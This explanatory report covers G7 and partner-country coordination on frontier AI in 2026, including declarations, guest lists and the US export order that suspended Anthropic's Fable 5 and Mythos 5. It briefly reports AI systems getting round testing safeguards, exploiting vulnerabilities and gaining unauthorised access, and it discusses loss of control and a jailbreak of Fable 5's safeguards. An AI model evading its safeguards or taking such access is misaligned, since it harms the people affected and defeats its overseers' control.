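# How the G7 and Invited Countries Such as Singapore and Australia Coordinate on Frontier AI

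## What the G7 is and why frontier AI reached its agenda

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders meet once a year, and their ministers and officials meet far more often. The European Union also attends every summit. Malay Mail (2026) explains that the EU never holds the chair because it is a bloc of 27 states rather than a single nation.

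Since 2023 the members have used this forum to discuss frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. In June 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) cited GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 as models whose reasoning abilities would have seemed incomprehensible two years earlier. A year later, the leaders' attention was on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had launched on 9 June 2026. A handful of American companies build most frontier models, but people everywhere use them or could be harmed if one fails or a criminal gets hold of it. The other six members, and countries outside the group such as Singapore and Australia, therefore want some say over these models.

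### How the group works

The G7 grew out of the first oil crisis. Six countries met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, and Canada joined them a year later. Russia took part from the late 1990s until 2014, when the others excluded it over its annexation of Crimea. The G7 has no founding treaty. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) states that the group has no legal existence, no permanent secretariat and no "official members".

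The G7 has no secretariat, so the member that holds the presidency for the calendar year sets the agenda, hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings and provides the resources for them. Canada held the presidency in 2025 and France in 2026. The United States takes over for 2027, so the government with legal authority over most frontier AI developers will also decide how much time the G7 spends on them.

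The presidency also chooses the invited countries, which are states outside the G7 that it asks to join a summit or a single session. The invitation confers no lasting status. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), listed members and invited countries under separate headings. Invited countries also decide which documents to support. At the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, five of them supported the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), but only three supported the statement on growth that contained the leaders' passage on frontier AI.

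Between summits, the G7 works in tracks, each run by one set of ministries. France organised seven for 2026 (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups under them. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, prepare the summit. They first met under the French presidency at Versailles on 20–23 January, according to the calendar in the G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026).

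Frontier AI fits this structure badly, because it is a matter for several ministries at once. Four existing G7 groups deal with some part of it:

- a working group on digital policy and technology;
- a cybersecurity working group of national cyber agencies;
- a cyber expert group drawn from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors, which sits in the finance track;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which sits in the foreign affairs track.

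In October 2026 the digital ministers considered adding a high-level group to connect the tracks, for instance when a serious development in frontier AI affects all of them, but they made no decision.

G7 members do not vote, and a text goes out in the name of the whole group only when every member accepts the wording, so any member can have a sentence struck. The Banque de France describes the aim as finding points of convergence despite disagreements. By that measure the Evian summit did well, producing nine consensus documents by the count of IDDRI, a French policy institute. Chatham House judged in *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected but still fallen well short of what the world needs. One apparent French goal was just to keep President Donald Trump and the other six leaders talking constructively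 about a limited number of issues.

The scholars Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry have proposed that the G7 create a permanent secretariat and a steering trio of presidencies, and admit Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain, according to Kirton's (2026) survey of opinion before the summit.

### What a G7 text is worth

The G7 has no formal powers, as the Danish newspaper B.T. noted in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), and exists mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views. Its texts are not legally binding, and they differ in who endorsed them.

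A leaders' statement carries the most political weight because all the heads of state and government have agreed to it. The one that deals with frontier AI is the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), issued at Evian on 17 June, which covers the subject in one paragraph. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss further how AI may affect the financial sector, productivity and labour markets. They also asked the cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The leaders directed all of this at public bodies, and the paragraph places no duty on companies that build frontier models.

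A ministers' declaration also has the agreement of all members, but at the level of one track, and it is usually more detailed. The digital ministers adopted the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) in Paris on 29 May. They promised to "initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. They also commended the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

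A chair's statement is weaker because the presidency issues it in its own name as a summary of the discussion, and the other members need not have agreed to the wording. France issued one after the digital ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) goes through the Japanese government's provisional translation of the statement. In that account, the French presidency, rather than the members, recognised that frontier models cross borders and that their opportunities and risks are therefore inherently global. The Paris Call of 9 November, a declaration outside the G7 that the United States did not sign, presents almost the same sentence as the shared view of its signatories. This suggests, but does not prove, that at least one G7 member was unwilling to endorse the wording in October.

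Texts without legal force can still lead to lasting institutions. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

### The dangers that governments named in 2026

The G7's first list of AI concerns covered transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. Ministers named these as shared priorities at an online meeting on 7 September 2023, according to Japan's Cabinet Office in *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). For frontier models, governments in 2026 concentrated on three dangers.

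The most immediate concern is cyber attack. A model that can find flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this worry about Anthropic's Mythos, which was built to help defenders find coding flaws but could "turbo-charge" attacks on the same systems. Attackers can also target the model itself. In October the French presidency treated cybersecurity problems in frontier models separately from the use of those models by criminals or hostile states. When the G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9–10 November, they warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyber attacks and other crime, according to the Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*.

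Governments also fear that a model could help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They worry mostly that it could supply some of the technical help an attacker would otherwise need from trained colleagues. In May the G7 ministers named chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and France repeated that list in October. Neither G7 text explains why it omits nuclear capabilities, which the Paris Call includes by referring to "CBRN".

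Loss of control is a different danger because it needs no malicious user. It occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), links loss of control to the growing autonomy of models and to misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developers did not intend.

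This was also the last of the three to appear. In May the digital ministers mentioned only design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but in October the chair's statement referred to unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios. In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement by 22 political leaders. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The call was released at the same time as a brief on loss of human control by the UN's scientific panel on AI, as WAM reported in *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Given the order of events, these incidents and warnings probably influenced the discussion. But the G7's October text was a chair's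 statement, so it cannot by itself establish that all seven members accept the term "loss of control".

### Why the subject came back, and who holds the power

Frontier AI had nearly dropped off the agenda at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, where the leaders' main AI text dealt with prosperity and adoption. Shamir and Khullar saw this as part of a wider turn among governments from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. France restored AI to prominence in 2026. Its presidential office put the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Evian guest list, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*.

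That guest list gives a fair picture of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, has an American parent. Other G7 members have much smaller developers, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. China, which takes no part in the G7, also has strong developers. The Straits Times report describes US firms as dominant in cloud computing, semiconductor design and cutting-edge AI research, and cites critics who say Europe is years behind.

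The US government has jurisdiction over companies on its soil, so it can give them orders about what they build and whom they serve. Other governments are mostly customers. They can regulate what a company sells in their territory, as the European Union does through its AI Act, and they can decline to buy. They can also test a model if the developer or the US government lets them, but they have little direct authority over decisions made while a model is still in development.

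On Saturday 13 June, two days before the summit opened, Anthropic announced that it was closing its users' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched four days earlier. According to B.T., the company said the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that foreigners have no access to the two models. By the Wednesday of the summit, the leaders were discussing a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restriction. *G7 summit focuses on contentious future of AI and US dominance* (Associated Press, 2026) presented American dominance of the industry as a subject of the closing day in its own right. A second report, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Associated Press, 2026), gave the European aim in its headline. But Europeans also wanted to use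 the technology, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, told the leaders and executives that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

Countries in this position are often called middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight. By that definition, every G7 member except the United States is a middle power. So are Australia and Singapore, which are outside both the G7 and the small group of countries with a leading frontier developer.

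Australia is a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, but Singapore is not. The OECD does much of the G7's technical work on AI. It supports the Hiroshima reporting framework, and 春夏冬 lists it as the only participant from outside the G7 in the October session on AI security. Membership therefore gives Australia a voice in an organisation that helps run the G7's AI work. Australia was also a summit guest in 2019 and 2025. Singapore has to rely more on invitations and its own arrangements. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and Singapore's, Lawrence Wong, both signed the September call.

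### The main dates

Only the Hiroshima, Evian and October entries below are G7 events. The others involved different and sometimes much wider sets of countries.

- **May 2023:** G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima start the process that leads, in October, to a voluntary code of conduct for developers.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including the United States and China sign a declaration on frontier risks.
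- **21–22 May 2024:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **15–17 June 2026:** G7 leaders meet in Evian and ask finance and cyber officials to look further into frontier models.
- **21 September 2026:** The President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters in New York.
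- **20 October 2026:** G7 digital ministers discuss frontier AI online, and France issues its chair's statement.
- **9 November 2026:** Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call, which the Prime Minister of Canada posted as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Proposals for what should come next fall into four groups. Some people think the United States should lead a coalition of trusted countries, because it alone has direct authority over most frontier developers. Others want the G7 to align its members' national approaches, starting with the Hiroshima code. A third group wants middle powers such as Canada, Australia and Singapore to combine their influence so that they depend less on decisions made in Washington. The fourth group favors the United Nations, arguing that rules for a technology with worldwide effects will not hold unless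 China helps make them.

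## Who has been invited, and who has signed

These proposals involve different sets of countries, as did the meetings and declarations of 2026. Singapore and Australia signed a call for control of frontier models in September and an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November. Neither country was present when G7 digital ministers discussed the security of frontier models in October, and neither signed the Paris Call three weeks later.

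### How a country gets a seat

No rule governs admission, so the presidency can draw up a new guest list for each G7 meeting, as France did throughout 2026. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Adopter une déclaration commune sur la gouvernance de l’IA* lists only one country from outside the group, Kenya, among those present when the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. France invited Kenya and four others to the same ministers' October meeting. In November it brought a different set of guests to the foreign ministers' meeting, and press reports do not mention Kenya among them.

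Guests are often invited to only part of a meeting, because the presidency can hold some sessions without them. They also choose which texts to support, as they did at Evian.

The declarations outside the G7 came about differently. Finland and Norway published their September call with a first group of supporters and left it open to leaders of other countries, so a government could join without attending a meeting. For the Paris Call, President Emmanuel Macron brought together leaders, company heads and researchers, some of them by video. The San Francisco declaration came out of a retreat that the US State Department held for participants in Pax Silica, its initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI.

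| Gathering in 2026 | Host | Countries present | Countries signing | Singapore and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evian summit and its AI lunch, 15–17 June | France, as G7 presidency | G7 members, the EU and at least five invited countries; France also invited heads of AI companies | No signatures. Five invited countries supported the leaders' text on minors, and three supported the text with the passage on frontier AI | Attendance unconfirmed |
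| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Finland and Norway, at the UN in New York | Attendance not required | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Both signed |
| Digital ministers' online meeting, 20 October | France, as G7 presidency | AI security: G7 members, the EU and the OECD. Child protection: the same, plus Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea | No signatures. France issued a chair's statement on AI security | Neither on the participant list |
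| Foreign ministers' expanded AI session, Paris, 9 November | France, as G7 presidency | G7 members, the EU and Saudi Arabia; Brazil, Egypt, South Korea and Ukraine attended the wider meeting | No signatures reported | Neither among the reported guests |
| Paris Call, 9 November | France, outside the G7 | About 50 people, including leaders, company heads and the US Treasury Secretary | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Neither signed; attendance unconfirmed |
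| San Francisco declaration, 15 November | United States, through Pax Silica | At least the ten signatories | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States | Both signed |

Twenty-nine states signed at least one of the three declarations, but none signed all three. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the two that deal with the safety of frontier models. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call and the San Francisco declaration, while Japan and the United Kingdom signed in Paris and San Francisco. The G7 members did not act as a bloc. Canada and Germany signed in September, four signed in Paris, three signed in San Francisco, and Italy signed none of the three.

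### The split of 20 October

The October meeting is the clearest example of a presidency inviting different countries to discuss different subjects. France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted it online as a follow-up to the May ministerial and the Evian summit. The agenda had two items, AI security and the protection of young people online. According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese ministry's account, only the G7 members, the EU and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the second item.

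France had a practical reason to want more countries in the discussion of young people. It proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, which would be more useful if researchers in many countries contributed. The participants expect to hold further talks on setting it up. Five invited countries had already supported the leaders' text on minors at Evian, so France had a group outside the G7 to work with.

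The discussion of AI security was more sensitive. Ministers talked about how to share information and how to report and respond quickly when a cyberattack involves advanced AI, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. France may have kept the group small because governments are usually careful about whom they tell of weaknesses in their own systems. The chair's statement also stressed the G7's "unique role" as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate. That could justify a closed session, but it doesn't explain why a country such as South Korea would not count as like-minded.

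Japan offered countries that were not at the meeting a looser connection to the G7. Its minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that Japan would use the Hiroshima process's Friends Group to spread G7 values more widely. The group is a voluntary association of governments that support the spirit of the process, and in August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU as members. Joining lets a government associate itself with the G7's approach, but membership did not get any government into the October discussion of incidents and risks.

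### The foreign ministers' session

Less than three weeks later, France opened a discussion of frontier AI to guests at the G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November. The session, held on the first day, covered how frontier models might affect international security and how governments could coordinate better on the risks. Arab News, citing the Saudi Press Agency, called it an expanded session with invited partners on AI.

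Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the Saudi foreign minister, attended that session. Ministers from Brazil, Egypt, South Korea and Ukraine were at the two-day meeting and probably joined the session too, since it was meant for invited partners, but the report confirms only the Saudi minister's attendance. Brazil, Egypt and South Korea had also been guests in October, when France admitted them only to the talks on child protection. So France did not exclude these countries from all discussion of frontier AI. The two meetings were on different tracks and most likely involved different kinds of information. Foreign ministers can discuss a technology's strategic effects in general terms, whereas the digital ministers were considering how to exchange reports of actual incidents.

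The rest of the agenda also helps to explain the guest list. The ministers were in Paris to talk about Russia's war against Ukraine, the conflict with Iran, and energy, as well as AI. Ukraine and Saudi Arabia would be obvious guests even if AI were not on the agenda.

### Where the published lists disagree

Press reports and official pages give different numbers of signatories for the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, while the Government of the Netherlands lists nine of each. The Dutch list adds three countries (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Stanciuc's article appeared on the evening of 10 November, after the Dutch page went online that morning, but it may have relied on an earlier list. The Dutch page is the better authority because the Dutch government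 is a signatory and its page names every party.

With six countries, the Paris Call would have had the support of only two G7 members, France and Canada. With nine, it had four, including the United Kingdom and Japan, which had not signed the September call. Germany is absent from both versions, although its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had signed in September.

Sources differ by one country on how many signed the September call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a press release from one of the two initiators, counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland also published the names, which include both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The figure of 21 may come from subtracting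 the Commission's Ursula von der Leyen from the 22 names and assuming that each remaining name represents a different country. The call was open, so another country could in principle have joined overnight, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* listed the same 20 states after Singapore's prime minister had commented on 22 September.

The Straits Times also described Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but its list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the description holds only for East and South-East Asia. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing. Italy did not sign either, so five of the seven G7 members were not signatories at the launch.

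### Whether Singapore and Australia were asked

No confirmed account shows whether France invited Singapore or Australia to Evian, to the October meeting or to either of the November events in Paris, or whether either country declined. A country missing from a list may not have been invited, may have declined, or may have attended without signing, as the United States did when its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris Call discussions.

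Their other decisions make it unlikely that they object to working with others on frontier AI. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he supported the September call because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards will need international cooperation. He added that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. The Paris Call names the September call as one of the efforts it builds on. But this does not show that Singapore would have signed in Paris if asked, because a government that agrees with a declaration's aims may still have doubts about its wording or timing.

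Both countries have worked with the whole G7 on these risks before. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a statement on severe AI risks. The British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Singapore, Australia and all seven G7 members among the signatories. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

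### What could explain the choices

The 2026 lists do not match technical capacity well, though it would be a sensible basis for choosing partners, since governments with skilled evaluators can contribute more to joint work on frontier models. There was some sign of selection by capacity at the 2024 Seoul summit. Alongside the broad ministerial statement, ten countries and the EU signed a separate text on AI safety science, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, which was meant to link existing publicly backed institutes. South Korea hosted that summit, yet France left it out of the October 2026 session on AI security. The September call included a request that governments make sure countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise, which implies that some of its intended supporters do not have enough of their own.

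A country's role in the supply chain explains its membership in Pax Silica, an initiative on chips, minerals and energy. Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia joined the United States in signing its founding declaration in December 2025, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) By June 2026 the initiative had at least 20 member states and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Only ten countries, including these six, signed the San Francisco accord in November. The Netherlands did not, even though the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips. A country's importance to the supply chain may therefore explain why it is in the initiative, but not which of the initiative's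 texts it signs.

The San Francisco group also had a different purpose from the others. Its declaration concerns protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text and lists security and resilience as one of five proposed working groups. Singapore's and Australia's signatures are evidence that Washington regards both countries as useful partners in supplying and protecting AI, but signing does not give either country access to American frontier models or a part in testing them.

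Regional balance is clearest in the October guest list. Its five countries came from Latin America, North Africa, South Asia, East Africa and East Asia, which looks deliberate. Supporters of the September call also came from several regions and included Kenya and South Africa, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. The San Francisco declaration had no signatory from Africa or Latin America, although Argentina and Costa Rica were members of Pax Silica. A host that wants to present its project as global has more reason to seek signatures from every region than one that wants to protect a supply chain.

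The host's own diplomacy fits more of the entries in the table than any other factor. Finland and Norway, which initiated the September call, and their Nordic or Baltic neighbours made up six of the 20 states behind it. France, which had not signed the call, issued its own declaration seven weeks later. Britain and Japan signed the French declaration, though they had not signed the September call. In the week of that call, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies. In March, Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, praised the United Arab Emirates' conduct during the Iran war and then spoke of reaffirming how much Washington values its relationship with the country.

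Almost any guest list can be made to fit this explanation, which is a weakness. Every host has diplomatic reasons for every invitation, and outsiders rarely learn which one mattered. But the explanation does account for why the same country can be welcome in one format and absent from the next, which a fixed standard of capacity or importance would not.

### Should democracy be a condition?

The G7 describes itself as a group of democracies, but none of the wider gatherings in 2026 was limited to democracies. Bahrain signed both the September call and the Paris Call. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco, and Saudi Arabia attended the foreign ministers' session on AI. All four are monarchies whose rulers do not face competitive national elections.

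There is a good case for applying such a test to the most sensitive work. Governments that test frontier models may learn how to bypass the models' safeguards or use the models to break into computer systems, and they could turn that knowledge against journalists or political opponents. Courts, elected parliaments and a free press make such abuse harder to hide and easier to punish. They also make promises more credible. The signatories of the Paris Call promised whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. An employee in Bahrain has less reason to rely on that promise than one in Norway, because the courts and newspapers that would have to enforce it or expose a breach are less independent there. Shared political values may also make it easier for a small group to agree on what counts as misuse.

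But the dangers do not depend on how a country is governed. Criminals can launch an attack through servers in the Gulf or in Canada, and the local authorities may be the only people able to stop it quickly. A club of democracies that shared its warnings only among members would lose reports from places where companies increasingly build and run AI. China makes a broader objection. Asked about the San Francisco declaration, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. China has an obvious interest in saying so, and her complaint about ideology fits that declaration poorly because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it. The complaint would better fit a group that admitted only democracies.

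Being a democracy also did not reliably predict whether a country would make commitments on frontier safety. Of the seven G7 democracies, two signed the September call and four signed the Paris Call, while Bahrain, which is not a democracy, signed both. Signing is easy, so this does not prove that Bahrain will do more than Germany or the United States. But admitting only democracies would have excluded some willing signatories without bringing in the most important absentee, the United States.

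Singapore shows how hard it would be to draw the line, because ratings differ on whether its political system is a democracy. Opposition parties contest regular elections, but the same party has governed since 1959, and critics object to restrictions on the press and public protest. A strict threshold could exclude Singapore, which signed the September call and helped to found Pax Silica. If the members chose a looser threshold that admitted Singapore, they would have to explain why they were excluding other governments that hold elections and have similar restrictions.

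Governments could avoid some of this trouble by setting a narrower condition. Before sharing a dangerous test result, they could ask whether the recipient has secure facilities, legal limits on how its security services may use the information, and an independent body able to investigate a leak. Many democracies would meet this condition, though not automatically, and Singapore could show what protections it has without first having to defend its elections. The condition should be looser for urgent warnings about an attack under way, because withholding one from an undemocratic government would also leave that country's hospitals and banks exposed.

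## The view that the United States should lead a coalition

The US government can prevent another government from obtaining a frontier model by forbidding its export, even if that government has secure laboratories and strict limits on its security services. An American-led coalition would set common rules for the most capable models, enforce them through American law and give its partners reliable access in return. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly proposed this to the leaders at Evian in June 2026, five days after a US order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

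### The case for American leadership

Supporters of this view argue first that the United States can enforce rules that its allies cannot. If Canada or Japan decides that a model is too dangerous to release, it can keep the model off its own market, but people elsewhere can still use it against Canadian or Japanese targets. The US government can order the developer to stop. It also controls exports of the advanced chips that American firms design, so a coalition it led could deny computing power to countries that ignored the rules. These controls work better when allies join, since Dutch and Japanese firms make equipment that chip factories need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked at Evian for coordinated limits on chip exports to China, according to Quartz (2026), which cited unnamed people familiar with the talks.

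The argument for American leadership also rests on what US intelligence agencies know. A test can show that a model finds flaws in software, but judging whether real attackers would gain much from it requires knowing what they can already do. Few governments know as much about this as the United States does. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, both had a say in whether Fable 5 could return to the market.

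In return, partners would get to use the models, which matters most for cyber defence. Before the June order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to scan their own systems. Some of these organisations run hospitals or supply power and water. An organisation with such a model can repair a flaw before an intruder finds it. After the Evian lunch, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards could be a "pathway helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

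A coalition could also move faster than the G7, which needs every member to agree. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said the initiative arose from a need for something more agile than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

These arguments establish that the United States could enforce rules better than anyone else, but not that it would enforce the rules its partners want. Much of the disagreement about American leadership is over whether it would.

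### What the company heads proposed at Evian

The leaders and company heads met over lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury. The guests included Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and executives from Meta, Mistral AI, Cohere and Salesforce, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

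The lunch was closed to the press, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from CNBC. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) noted that CNBC relied on two anonymous sources and that the lunch produced no binding commitments. According to those sources, Amodei and Hassabis both called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* relayed that Amodei, who went into more detail, wanted countries to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on trade rules for chips and hardware that would exclude China. He also said that AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence needed international coordination.

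Altman reportedly proposed an international forum with shared testing standards, in which experts would review models' capabilities and risks. Members of such a forum could begin technical work without first agreeing on export controls. Amodei's plan would require governments to decide who may buy chips and who may use the best models. The two companies' positions on leadership were closer. Lehane said on the record that the United States would lead the process and described the participants as "different democratic countries".

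Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. His office did not answer CNBC's request for comment, so the only sources for this are the same unnamed people. Carney had said in Dublin, on his way to the summit, that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that countries should "build out and diversify" their access, according to an Associated Press report in Outlook India. He may well accept American leadership as the quickest route to common rules while still wanting Canada to have other suppliers.

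The companies had commercial interests. Anthropic was trying to get its models back on sale, and every American developer would gain from rules that kept its foreign markets open. Those interests don't make the proposal wrong, but governments should discount Lehane's claim that countries and laboratories were "coalescing" around it. No government at the lunch has published a plan for such a coalition.

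### The June order and the suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and was available to a limited set of users.

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was an export control directive, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive goods from foreign buyers. It applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to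 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off access for everyone. Other businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software could also break the order if a foreign employee used that software, even in an American office.

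Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of the cause. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details, but that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. An administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted or the company played down a real weakness.

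Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to how the government had made the decision. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a statutory process that would be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June creating a framework for voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI pressed the administration to turn it into a settled procedure, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In late June, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

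According to Anthropic's statement, Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, spent weeks before Fable 5's launch helping to test its safeguards. British users still lost the model, along with everyone else. This is awkward for allies because it shows that they can contribute to the testing a coalition would need and still have no protection from an American order.

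### Whether the trusted partners scheme ever existed

A possible way around the order came up within three days. At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about wider access for "trusted partners". *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, attributes this account to three diplomatic sources. It was still undecided whether the partners would be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with allies.

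Washington's signals were also inconsistent. On 16 June, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the administration would refuse G7 allies access altogether, but the scheme was still under discussion the next day.

The US government then used the phrase more narrowly. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), which cited a letter that Bloomberg News had seen. Capacity reported that these partners were about 100 American organisations approved in advance, which left out allied governments.

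Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would be available to users globally. In exchange, the company promised the US government that it would look for security risks and address them before they caused harm, according to DW, which cited a letter from Lutnick. GovCon Wire counted four commitments, including one to expand the government's access to models for evaluation before release. Neither account mentions a promise to any other government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly on access by foreigners.

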